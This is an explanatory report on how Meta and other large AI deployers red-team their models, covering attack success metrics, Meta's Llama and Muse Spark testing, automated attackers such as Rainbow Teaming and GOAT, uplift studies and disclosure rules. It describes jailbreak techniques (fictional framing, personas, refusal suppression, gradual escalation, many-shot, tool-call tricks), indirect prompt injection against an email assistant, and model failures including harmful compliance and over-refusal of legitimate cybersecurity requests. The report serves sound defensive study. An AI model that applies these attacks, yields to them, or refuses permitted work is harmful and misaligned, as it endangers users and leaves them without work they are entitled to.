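# Published red-teaming practice at Meta, Amazon, Salesforce, IBM, Apple and other large AI deployers

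## What is product red teaming, and in what form do companies publish it?

Red teaming is the practice of attacking one's own system, manually or with automated tools, to find failures before others do. For a generative AI product, such as a chatbot or an assistant that acts inside other software, testers try to make it produce harmful text, leak data or take unauthorised actions, so that the company can fix the problems. Meta, Amazon, Salesforce, IBM, Apple and other large companies publish part of this work, but the documents vary considerably in how much a reader can check.

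The name comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to the Prussian army's Kriegsspiel of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The paper then follows it through Cold War simulations to the US National Security Agency, which used red teams against classified computer systems in the 1980s. Few AI researchers knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Within a year, the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

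People in the field still use "red teaming" to mean different things. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), a tester at an outsourcing firm described simulating hackers who look for flaws in networks and systems, while a risk manager described testing in advance so that an AI does not produce harmful content. NVIDIA, in *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, counts both as red teaming but separates them. Security red teaming tests for breaches of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and content red teaming tests for outputs that break the rules set for the model. A company that says it red-teamed a product may have done either.

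### Benchmarks and penetration tests

A benchmark is a fixed list of prompts given to every model in the same form, which makes it useful for comparing versions but poor at finding new failures. A developer can also train on a public list or patch against it, so, as NVIDIA points out, a perfect score does not show that a model is secure, although a low score does show that it has weaknesses. Red teamers look for failures that nobody has listed yet, and a single successful attack proves that a failure is possible. The two methods overlap in practice because companies save successful attacks and replay them against later models. Any rate measured on those saved attacks is a benchmark result, even if the company labels it "red teaming".

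In a conventional penetration test, testers look for exploitable flaws in networks, software and access controls. A flaw such as a missing permission check usually behaves the same way every time, and an engineer can fix it. Language models, by contrast, normally sample their answers, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the next try. They also receive instructions and data in the same stream of text. And some failures, such as a biased answer or a promise the company never authorised, involve no broken software at all. A penetration test of an AI product is still useful, but it tests for only some of the ways the product can fail.

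### The model and the product built on it

A company might use a language model to build a customer-service assistant that reads incoming emails and can change a customer's account. Besides the model, the assistant would have a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), guardrails (separate filters that check inputs and outputs), tools for looking up and editing accounts, and some monitoring.

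A model-level test covers only the model, without the rest of the product. The tester might ask it for a convincing fraudulent letter and record whether it complies. In a system-level test, the tester attacks the finished product, for example by emailing the assistant as a stranger would and checking whether an account has changed.

Red teaming the model alone can give different results from red teaming the whole product. If the model follows a hostile instruction, the attack may still fail because the account tool requires a code that only the customer has. The product may also fail even though the model refused every harmful request in the laboratory, because the tool accepts any customer number the model passes to it. Model-level results are useful to everyone who builds on the model, but only as a starting point. System-level results are closer to the actual exposure, but they apply to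 one configuration and only until the company changes it.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that current practice focuses too much on the model. They propose "macro-level" red teaming, which is broader than a system-level test in the sense used here. It covers seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement, and starts with whether the problem needs AI at all. For the email assistant, a team would ask early on whether software that reads messages from strangers should be able to edit accounts.

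### Kinds of attack, and who carries them out

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce content its rules forbid. For example, a customer might attempt one by asking for fraud instructions as part of a fictional story. In a direct prompt injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions, for example to get a refund above the limit in the system prompt. Writers often use the two terms loosely, and a single message can be both.

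In indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the assistant's user by hiding instructions in data the assistant reads, such as a web page, file or email. For example, an attacker might email a customer-service address with text that gets the assistant to replace the recovery address on somebody else's account. The account's owner has done nothing unusual and may not notice the attack. Testing the model on its own can show whether it tends to follow instructions planted in a document, but not whether the attack would change an account, because the model isn't connected to one in the test.

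Some companies also include accidental misuse in red teaming. Salesforce's *AI Red Teaming* covers "benign misuse" as well as malicious attacks, and gives the example of a user who asks for a marketing segment of likely sneaker buyers and gets one sorted by age or gender. This usage is broader than the one most security teams would recognise, because it includes cases with no adversary.

Human testers know the product and its users and can follow a hunch, but they are slow. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes automated testing as having three parts: an attack model that writes the inputs, a target that answers them and a judge model that evaluates the answers. The simplest automated attacks replay a fixed list of inputs or vary it at random. Salesforce's "fuzzing" combines human and automated testing by generating random variants of attacks that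 people have already shown to work. An adaptive attacker, often itself a language model, changes its next attempt based on the target's last answer. It may also spread the attack over several messages in one conversation, which is called a multi-turn attack. Real attackers adapt too, so a low attack success rate on a fixed list is weak evidence that a product will withstand a determined person.

### Counting successes

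Somebody or something has to decide whether an attack worked. This is the judge, which may be a person, a simple rule (does the answer contain a certain phrase?) or another model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write it as a function J that takes a harmful prompt P and the system's response R and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The attack success rate, or ASR, is then the average over n attacks:

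ASR = [J(R₁; P₁) + J(R₂; P₂) + … + J(Rₙ; Pₙ)] / n

If testers send the customer-service assistant 200 hostile emails and 30 of them lead to an unauthorised change, the attack success rate (ASR) is 30/200, or 15%. Some companies count attacked targets instead of single attempts, and both the number of tries per target and the choice of judge can change the figure substantially. Chouldechova and colleagues treat any such rate as an estimate of the chance of success under a stated threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, what the attacker may do, and what counts as harm. A rate published without these details describes little beyond the exercise that produced it.

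Small samples are a separate problem, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) focuses on the hardest case, rare events. If 100 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be nearly 3% at 95% confidence, which is high for an assistant that handles a million emails.

An assistant that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless. Careful testers therefore also measure false refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests, such as a customer asking to correct her own address.

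### The forms of publication

The fullest accounts usually appear in model reports, which developers also call model cards or system cards. A company releases one with a new model, and a section of it may describe the red teaming, including the categories of harm, who attacked the model, how many attempts they made and how often the attempts succeeded. Readers can draw conclusions from such a section if it states who or what judged the results and how the model was configured. The section normally describes the model around its release date, and the company chooses which results to include.

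Some developers also publish a report under their own risk framework. The framework sets thresholds in advance for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and in the report the company argues that a model stays below them or that its safeguards suffice. The evidence may include an uplift study, which compares how far people get at a harmful task with and without the model's help. These reports help readers check whether a company kept its earlier promise, but they are much less useful to readers worried about hijacked customer accounts.

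Service cards describe a cloud service to its customers, covering its intended uses, its known limits and, in general terms, how the company tested it. This helps customers decide where not to use the service.

Engineering blog posts describe methods and organisation well but often report few results. The Salesforce post, a typical example, explains how the company divides manual from automated testing and names two products that outside experts attacked, a coding assistant and a research model called PixelPlayground. One aim of the attacks was to elicit biased or toxic code. The post does not give the number of attempts or the number of failures.

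A released tool comes closest to letting outsiders repeat the work, because they can read the code and run the same attacks. It shows what the company knows how to test, but readers need another document to learn whether the company runs the tool on its own products before launch and what it finds.

Bounty announcements offer outsiders money for reporting flaws. They show which products and kinds of failure the company will pay for, and the exclusions can be just as informative. A later count of paid reports is hard to interpret because it depends on how many people looked for flaws and how hard they looked.

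### Why companies publish

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the US government that cover most of the forms of publication above. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commits them to internal and external red teaming, to public disclosure of their procedures, to bounties, contests or prizes for people who find weaknesses, and to reports that include the results of adversarial testing.

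Where the July text mentions particular models, however, it applies only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the day, which included GPT-4 and Amazon's Titan. A second round followed in September. Its text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead sets the threshold at each company's own most advanced model, which brought in firms well behind the frontier. Salesforce cites its White House commitments as the reason for its outside testing.

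The law now covers some of this practice. In the European Union, providers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers can show compliance by signing a voluntary code. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. The chapter lists red teaming as an evaluation method and bug bounties as a way to monitor models after release, and it requires safeguards that are sufficiently robust to jailbreaking.

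The code calls for far more disclosure to the regulator than to the public. Providers give the EU's AI Office a Model Report with all relevant evaluation results, an account of how they scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. They publish a summary, with sensitive material removed, only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Amazon, IBM, ServiceNow, Google and Microsoft among the signatories, but not Meta, Apple, Salesforce or NVIDIA. Companies that have not signed must still follow the underlying law where it covers their models.

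The main legal duty in force in the United States in late 2026 comes from California's SB 53. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a risk framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party involvement. They can make the disclosures for each model in a system card, and may redact trade secrets and security details. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so what developers publish on that subject carries somewhat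 more weight than ordinary company claims.

Illinois followed with an act that the governor signed on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers, from 2028, to commission annual independent audits and post a redacted version (National Law Review, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act, from December 2025, takes effect the same day (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The states have gone ahead although President Trump warned them not to regulate AI (Levy, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

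According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), all three state laws use the 10²⁶ threshold, which only a handful of models now exceed. California limits its definition of catastrophic risk to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A customer-service assistant that gives a thief access to one person's account falls far below that level of harm, so SB 53 does not require a company that tests for this failure to publish its findings.

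## How did Meta red-team the Llama models?

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, the same month it made its voluntary commitments to the White House, and described the red teaming in the accompanying paper. The Llama models are open-weight, so anyone who accepts the licence can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own hardware. Llama 3 followed in 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. The Muse models have since succeeded the Llama line.

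Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta's testers moved from testing ordinary chat to testing long documents, several languages and tools, but the published accounts became less precise about the red teaming itself. Meta reported the number of testers and a measure of how often they succeeded for Llama 2, but not for Llama 3. For Llama 3, it added two experiments on whether the model helps attackers.

### Llama 2

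More than 350 people red-teamed Llama 2, according to *Llama 2* (2023). They were employees, contract workers and people from outside vendors, and their fields included cybersecurity, election fraud, civil rights and creative writing. Meta gave them definitions of the risk categories and a few examples. Each person then joined a subteam that worked on one category of harm, such as human trafficking or unqualified health advice, or one style of attack, such as misspelled requests or long dialogues. After each conversation, the tester recorded which risks it involved and rated them on a five-point scale.

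One tester reported that asking for a song, story or poem reliably produced content that the model otherwise refused to provide. Another had most success with requests phrased in positive, empowering language. Early versions of the model often produced unsafe content without noting that it was inappropriate. Slightly later versions tended to label the content inappropriate and then provide it anyway. Meta says it had fixed this in the latest versions.

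To track progress, Meta measured how many successful attacks a tester could write in an hour:

γ = prompts that triggered a violating response / person-hours of testing

The paper calls γ the model's "robustness", although a lower value is better. On the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, γ fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. The average time a tester needed to find a violation rose from about 33 minutes to more than two hours. Even at the lower rate, 350 people would find over 150 violating prompts in an hour.

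γ is better than an attack success rate in that it accounts for effort, but it depends on who is attacking. The paper does not report how many people took part in each round or whether the same people came back, and γ would also fall if testers were running out of ideas.

Meta also used attack prompts that had worked in earlier exercises as a benchmark. Each new candidate model rejected 90% of them on average.

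Meta also used data from the red-team exercises in two kinds of training. In the first, annotators wrote prompts meant to elicit unsafe behaviour and the safe answers the model should have given, and Meta fine-tuned the model on these pairs. After a few thousand examples, it switched to the second, in which each annotator wrote an attack and picked the safest of several answers from the model. Meta used these choices to train a reward model, which then scored answers during reinforcement learning.

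This makes the fall in γ harder to interpret. Meta trained the model on the testers' attacks before having testers attack it again, so their job was likely to get harder. It may not have become equally hard for people with different ideas about how to attack the model.

More safety training also meant more false refusals. They stayed rare on ordinary requests (about 0.05%) but were much more common on a set of 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe called "Christmas Crack". The red teaming covered only English output, although the prompts included other languages. Meta also tested whether the models could help people produce weapons, but reported only that the findings were "marginal and were mitigated".

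### Llama 3

For Llama 3, Meta's red team consisted of specialists in cybersecurity, adversarial machine learning, responsible AI and content integrity, along with people who knew the languages and problems of particular markets. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) does not give the team's size. The team first tested one capability at a time and later several together, mostly by hand but with some automated multi-turn attacks.

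In English, long conversations generally led to more harmful output than single prompts. Several attacks worked on one version of the model after another, particularly in combination:

- telling the model over several turns to avoid the phrases it normally uses to refuse
- presenting the request as hypothetical or fictional
- giving the model a persona, or giving the user a harmless-looking one
- asking for warnings and disclaimers, which seem to offer the model a way to comply while still sounding responsible
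- starting with a mild request and asking for slightly more each time

Gradual escalation is a particular problem for models that can handle long conversations. The testers found that the model had difficulty recovering once it had started to produce violating content, and a longer context gives more opportunities for this to happen.

Long contexts also allow many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges where an assistant answers harmful questions, then asks a real harmful question. Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 on examples of safe behaviour after such exchanges. It reports that this effectively neutralised attacks with up to 256 invented exchanges and had little effect on false refusals.

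Mixing languages in one conversation easily produced more violations than using a single language. Testers could also get violating answers in languages for which Meta had little safety data, but these answers were often too poor to be of much use to a real attacker. Some answers to prompts containing slang looked harmful until a specialist noticed that the model had misunderstood the slang.

Tool use gave the testers new ways to attack the model. In early versions, testers could request several tool calls at once, one of them harmful, and the model might make them all. Testers could also use encoded or fragmented text to trigger a search that the model would normally refuse, then use other techniques to get the results. Rewording a query over several turns also worked on many early versions. The paper does not report success rates for these attacks or how many still worked on the released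 model.

Meta did measure the final models on internal benchmarks, with more than 4,000 prompts for each capability or language. It acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce the numbers, so it does not name the competing models. Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), a blog post published with Llama 3.1, says the company also red-teamed the model for memorised information about private individuals, but gives no results.

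### Did Llama 3 help attackers?

The Llama 3 paper also reports two uplift studies, one on hacking and one on chemical and biological weapons.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Meta's cybersecurity tests, gives the fullest account of the hacking study. The participants were 62 Meta employees who volunteered, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Each person spent an hour on a simulated attack with internet access, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with both internet access and Llama 3 405B. The researchers recorded how many phases of the attack each person completed, from exploring the network to gaining higher privileges, and how long each phase took.

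| Group | Phases completed with Llama 3 | Change in time per phase |
|---|---|---|
| 31 novices | 22% more | about 9 min 12 s less |
| 31 experts | 6% fewer | about 1 min 44 s less |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge. Wan and colleagues conclude that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent". But they also say that results varied so much between people that the study could detect only large effects. A 22% gain for novices would matter, but the experiment was too small to show whether it was real.

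The order of the two hours is another problem. Everyone worked without the model first and could apply what they had learned in the second hour, which would make Llama 3 look more helpful than it was. Other factors made it look less helpful. Some sessions ran into scheduled meetings, and some volunteers were reluctant to interrupt long answers because they wanted the observers to have the complete output. Having half the volunteers start with the model would at least have dealt with the learning effect.

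In the study on chemical and biological weapons, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had no formal training in a relevant field, while others had some training and practical experience. The control teams could use the internet. The rest also had Llama 3, connected to web search, a code interpreter and a collection of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists scored how each plan handled acquiring the agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it. The criteria included scientific accuracy, detail, avoiding detection and the likelihood of success. To reduce bias, the specialists used a Delphi process, a structured procedure for bringing expert judgements closer together.

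Meta found no significant uplift overall, or in separate analyses of the 70B and 405B models and of chemical and biological scenarios. It concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of increasing the danger from such attacks.

The design seems better than that of the hacking study, because it had separate control teams and realistic tools. The paper mentions a power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size, and says the sample was large enough. But it does not give the number of participants, the effect size Meta was looking for, or the scores, so readers cannot tell how large an effect the study might have missed. A comparable study by the RAND Corporation had 45 participants and also found no statistically significant uplift over the internet, according to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024).

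Meta says in its blog post that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in either area. That is a fair description, but it doesn't prove there was none, and it applies only to the Llama 3 models of mid-2024.

### Automated attackers: Rainbow Teaming and GOAT

Meta's researchers also published two ways of automating the attacks. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) is designed to produce a varied collection of single prompts. It uses a grid with ten categories of harm along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. A language model takes a prompt from one cell and rewrites it to fit another, for example turning a role-play about planning a crime into a misspelled request about fraud. The target model answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the second cell. That cell then holds whichever prompt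 drew the more unsafe answer.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the grid worked against small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. This figure covers only the prompts that survived selection, not all attempts. Measured success also depended heavily on the judge. When the researchers aimed the method at 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, Llama Guard (Meta's safety classifier) counted successes on 41 of them, while the benchmark's classifier counted 7.

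Rainbow Teaming fine-tuned the small Llama 2 model on safe answers to 1,200 of the prompts its method had generated, then tested the model on 300 others. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, but it reached 39% when the full search was run again on the improved model. Testing only on the existing prompts would have suggested that the problem was solved. Meta used Rainbow Teaming to generate some of the safety training data for Llama 3.

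Rainbow Teaming generates single prompts, but people who try to jailbreak a chatbot usually send it several messages. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) presents an attacker that also works over several messages, the Generative Offensive Agent Tester (GOAT). The attacker is a "helpful-only" model, meaning one trained to help regardless of safety rules, and it had no special training in red teaming. Its attack techniques come from its instructions, so a tester can add a new one by describing it in plain language.

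The researchers gave it seven techniques:

- **Response priming:** dictating how the answer should begin.
- **Refusal suppression:** ruling out the usual wording of a refusal.
- **Topic splitting:** hiding the harmful request among unrelated harmless tasks.
- **Dual response:** asking for a safe answer and an unsafe one together.
- **Opposite intent:** getting a safe answer first and then asking for its reverse.
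- **Hypotheticals:** placing the request in an imagined situation.
- **Persona modification:** having the model play a character.

A conversation then runs as follows:

1. The attacker receives a harmful goal, along with the names and definitions of the techniques and examples of each.
2. It writes an observation about the target's last answer, a thought about how close the conversation is to the goal, a strategy for the next message, and the message itself.
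3. The program passes only the message to the target, which therefore sees an ordinary user and none of the reasoning.
4. The target's answer goes back to the attacker, and the cycle repeats for up to five turns.
5. When the conversation is over, a judge (Llama 3 70B, using JailbreakBench's instructions) compares each of the target's answers with the original goal. One unsafe answer is enough for a success.

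In one published example, the attacker tried to get a poem glorifying the Nazi party. It started with a persona and a fictional setting and avoided obviously alarming words. The first poem it got expressed moral doubts, so it changed the setting to remove them. GOAT opened most of its successful conversations with a hypothetical and used a wider mix of techniques in later turns.

Pavlova and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo and the smallest chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 on the 100 JailbreakBench behaviours. They held up to ten conversations for each behaviour and counted the attack as successful if any of them produced it, a measure they call ASR@10. ASR@10 was 97% for Llama 3.1 8B, 88% for GPT-4-Turbo and 85% for Llama 2 7B. GOAT did better than Crescendo, an earlier multi-turn method, on every target when both used the same attacker model and five-turn limit.

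Allowing ten tries greatly raises the chance of success. If a single conversation succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent and the goals equally difficult, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 97% when p is only 30%. The result is therefore not the chance that any one conversation goes wrong, but it is just as worrying, because a real user can also start ten conversations.

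The five-turn limit, by contrast, likely lowered GOAT's measured success. The researchers chose it because Llama 2 7B cannot handle much text at once, and they say that in limited tests GOAT did better against models that allowed longer conversations. They ran every attack against models using their default system prompts, and they describe no guardrails between GOAT and the Llama models. They did not report results for the larger Llama models.

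### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a larger one, Behemoth (*The Llama 4 Herd*, 2026). The model card recommends that developers do their own safety testing before deploying Llama 4, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' policies.

According to the card's passage on red teaming, quoted by ConductAtlas, Meta holds recurring exercises to discover risks through adversarial prompting and uses what it learns to improve its benchmarks and safety training data. The card lists three critical risk areas that receive additional attention: help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials; child safety; and enabling cyberattacks.

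The sentence about recurring exercises is almost the same as one in Meta's blog post on Llama 3.1, published nine months earlier. It describes a standing practice and gives little information about what Meta did to this model. The quoted passage contains no team size, number of attempts or success rate, so a reader cannot compare Llama 4 with Llama 2 on γ, or check whether the tool attacks that worked on early versions of Llama 3 still worked.

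Meta may have used GOAT to red-team Llama 4. Protect AI, which sells red-teaming software, says in its *Llama 4 Series Vulnerability Assessment* that Meta developed GOAT to improve the safety of the series. The GOAT paper came out six months before Llama 4 and includes no test of it.

### What open weights do to a system-level test

A company that runs its own chatbot can test the same system people will use. After launch, it can watch for misuse, block accounts and change the guardrails when somebody finds a way around them. Meta gives up most of this control when it releases a model's weights. A developer can leave out the guardrails, write a different system prompt or connect tools that Meta never tested. Meta can release a better version later, but it cannot withdraw the copies people already have.

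How much this matters depends on the attacker. Suppose a shop uses Llama to answer customers' emails and is worried about indirect prompt injection. The shop wants the guardrails to work, so it can learn something useful from Meta's system-level test, even if it still has to test its own configuration. But someone who downloads Llama to write fraudulent letters has no reason to install a filter that would block them, so testing Llama with its guardrails is almost useless for measuring the risk of this kind of misuse.

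Even a test of the model alone can overstate the protection, because anyone with the weights can retrain it. Samvelyan and colleagues drastically changed the behaviour of a small Llama model with 1,200 examples. Their aim was to make it safer, but fine-tuning in the opposite direction would probably take similarly few examples. The most relevant test for deliberate misuse therefore uses a model that no longer refuses. Wan and colleagues used helpful-only versions of Llama 3 in a phishing simulation. Neither uplift study mentions using such a model, which is a significant omission when anyone can modify the models.

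Version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework says that the type of release planned, whether internal, limited or full, influences what kind of evaluation Meta carries out beforehand.

Meta gives developers guardrails along with the model. The Llama 4 card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, says that the models "are not designed to be deployed in isolation" and points developers to three safeguards. Llama Guard is a classifier that checks the model's inputs and outputs, Prompt Guard looks for jailbreaks and injected instructions, and Code Shield looks for insecure code. Meta has kept developing these safeguards, and Llama Guard 4 covers images as well as text, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*.

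The Llama 3 paper reports results for an earlier version, Llama Guard 3, which reduced violations by 65% on average across Meta's benchmarks. In English it reduced them by 86%, but false refusals roughly doubled. In Italian it reduced them by only 48%, with 29% more false refusals. Developers can switch off individual categories of harm if false refusals are too much of a problem, so two products that use Llama Guard may have quite different protection.

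Prompt Guard detected 97.5% of jailbreaks in a set unlike its training data, but only 71.4% of indirect prompt injections. The shop in the example should therefore expect the filter to miss some hostile emails and limit what the assistant can do when that happens.

Meta argues that these risks are worth accepting because openness lets many more people find and fix problems. *Llama 2* says that academics, civil society, policymakers and industry must work together to expose the risks of current systems, and that open release makes this easier. The argument has some merit, because outside researchers can attack exactly the weights Meta released, as many times as they like, and publish the results without asking permission. With a closed service, the company can change the model between tests. But when outsiders find a serious flaw in a Llama model, the fix reaches only the developers who choose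 to install it.

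## What do Meta's Muse Spark reports disclose?

Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark, its first model after Llama. At the model's launch in April 2026, people could use it only through the Meta AI chatbot, so Meta could attack the same system that the public would get. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from 28 April 2026, describes these attacks in far more detail than Meta's documents on Llama 3 and Llama 4. It gives the number of attacks, the rules for judging them and several results that put Muse Spark well behind its competitors.

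Two more reports followed. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), from June, covers a version that spends longer on hard problems and has several AI agents work on them together. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), from July, covers an updated model that outside developers can build into their own products.

The April report gives model-level results under the name "Muse Spark" and system-level results under the name "Meta AI", which has a default Instant mode and a slower Thinking mode. Meta also kept a helpful-only version for measuring dangerous capabilities and writing attacks. Users have no access to the weights, so Meta did not test what would happen if somebody retrained the model to stop refusing, which was a serious concern with Llama.

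### The Advanced AI Scaling Framework

All three reports apply the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which replaced Meta's Frontier AI Framework in April 2026. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the new framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and, for the first time, loss of control over the AI. Meta writes threat scenarios for each area, such as a small group with little expertise learning to carry out complex laboratory work, and then tests the model without safeguards. If the model could contribute substantially to any scenario, Meta rates it "high risk" and may release it only once safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

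Muse Spark reached the high-risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons. By July, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 had also reached the threshold for cyberattacks. Meta released both models after adding safeguards, which it describes only in outline because the details would help attackers. The main public evidence that the chemical and biological safeguards work is a set of refusal rates. In April, for example, Meta AI refused 99.4% of the requests in a test about chemical agents. Meta rated the risks itself, with its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk as the key decision-makers.

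### How the jailbreak test works

Meta measured resistance to jailbreaks with StrongREJECT v2, an internal benchmark of 202 harmful behaviours, such as giving instructions for stealing a car. Meta took 161 of them from the public benchmark StrongREJECT, keeping those that would do serious harm, that a criminal would have a strong reason to attempt, and for which a language model would be more useful than public sources. Experienced red teamers helped Meta add the other 41 to cover a wider range of harms.

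An automated program then attacks the model in five stages, always in the same order:

1. It asks for the harmful content directly, with no attack.
2. It tries 23 published jailbreak templates, such as encoding the request or telling the model not to refuse.
3. It tries 15 combinations or variations of common techniques, such as fictional framing, and 15 more attacks that the helpful-only version of Muse Spark wrote for that behaviour.
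4. It tries 16 more sophisticated messages, some of them a full page long.
5. It hands over to an adaptive attacker, a language model that holds conversations of up to five turns. Senior red teamers supplied the attacker's strategies, and it uses each failed attempt to improve the next.

The program stops as soon as one attack succeeds, so a behaviour reaches stage five only after 70 single messages have failed. The attack success rate is the share of the 202 behaviours for which any attack worked, so it reflects many tries, like GOAT's ASR@10.

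The judge has two parts. The first is the original StrongREJECT judge, a language model that scores how fully an answer helps with the harmful request. Meta's staff read answers to which it had given at least 0.9 out of 1 and found that up to 30% were false positives, including some that did not answer the question. Meta therefore added a second model to audit all the answers above that line. The auditor checks whether the answer is irrelevant, superficial or little more useful than Wikipedia. It also scores the conversation against a checklist written for that case. If s₁ is the first judge's score for a conversation x, and s₂ is the auditor's score, then:

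J(x) = 1 if s₁(x) ≥ 0.9 and s₂(x) ≥ 0.8; otherwise J(x) = 0

Requiring both scores makes the recorded successes fairly convincing. But an answer that meets three-quarters of the auditor's checklist counts as a failed attack, even though it might be useful to a criminal. Meta chose the 0.8 threshold after looking at how the scores were distributed, and a lower threshold could have produced a higher attack success rate.

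### Why the product did worse than the model

In April, the attacks eventually succeeded on 90 of the 202 behaviours (44.6%) for Muse Spark, compared with 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 37.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 81.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Muse Spark resisted the long messages of stage four better than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but lost this advantage against the adaptive attacker that followed.

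The comparison is somewhat unfair to Muse Spark because Meta could not switch off filters that its competitors had built into their services. But Meta judged the other models by its own content policy, which their developers had not trained them to follow.

More surprisingly, the attacks succeeded on 52% of the behaviours against Meta AI in Thinking mode, even though the product has filters that the bare model lacks. The success rate was 63% before a late change.

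Meta traced most of this gap to the product's system prompt. The prompt prepares the model for the specific kinds of request the product is supposed to handle, which makes the model less likely to refuse in general. Meta also examined the model's reasoning and found cases where it tried to satisfy both the prompt's detailed product requirements and its safety rules, which could conflict with the model's safety training. The filters helped but did not always make up for this.

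Other results in the report fit that explanation. On OR-Bench, a public set of harmless prompts used to measure false refusals, Meta AI Thinking refused 5.1% and the bare model refused 8.0%. Scale AI, an outside company, ran a private jailbreak benchmark, FORTRESS, and also found Meta AI Thinking less safe than the bare model, with an average risk score of 24.0 compared with 20.3.

The product did better than the bare model in some areas. When testers asked for harmful web searches, the bare model carried out 18.3% of them and Meta AI Thinking only 1.1%. But the product's extra caution also led it to refuse more legitimate chat requests about cybersecurity. Meta AI Thinking refused 17.6% of these and the Instant mode 30.3%, compared with 11.0% for the bare model. Meta acknowledges that the product's cybersecurity defences may be too aggressive.

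Before launch, Meta revised the system prompt, which alone lowered the attack success rate from 63% to 52%. With 202 behaviours, each rate has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The remaining gap between the product and the model could therefore be partly due to chance, but the original gap of 18 points was too large to be explained that way. Meta would have missed the problem if it had tested only the model, or assumed that a product with filters must be at least as safe.

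Meta regards the jailbreak results as an upper bound on the risk because its program attacked Meta AI through a special connection that ordinary users did not have. The connection also lacked the misuse monitoring that might catch repeated attempts. These are good reasons to expect fewer successful attacks in practice. But 52% is an upper bound only for attackers who are no better than Meta's program, and somebody may well find a technique it did not try.

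### The human red team

HandshakeAI, an outside company, had people attack several pre-release versions and reported about 149 hours of work. The testers could get help from other language models but could not automate the attacks. They focused on sexual, violent and non-violent crimes, and on self-harm and suicide.

The testers made 58 attempts on Meta AI Thinking. Each attempt was a series of rewordings that ended when the tester succeeded or gave up, and took 1.62 hours on average. Nine attempts (15.5%) produced violations, or about one for every ten hours of work, and Meta and HandshakeAI agreed that all nine were violations. Testers of the improved version of the smallest Llama 2 model had needed a little over two hours per violation, but the comparison is only rough because the testers, targets and rules were different.

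The rate is also much lower than the 52% from the automated test. The two figures are compatible because the program could make dozens of attempts at every behaviour, while a human tester usually spent an hour or two on one line of attack.

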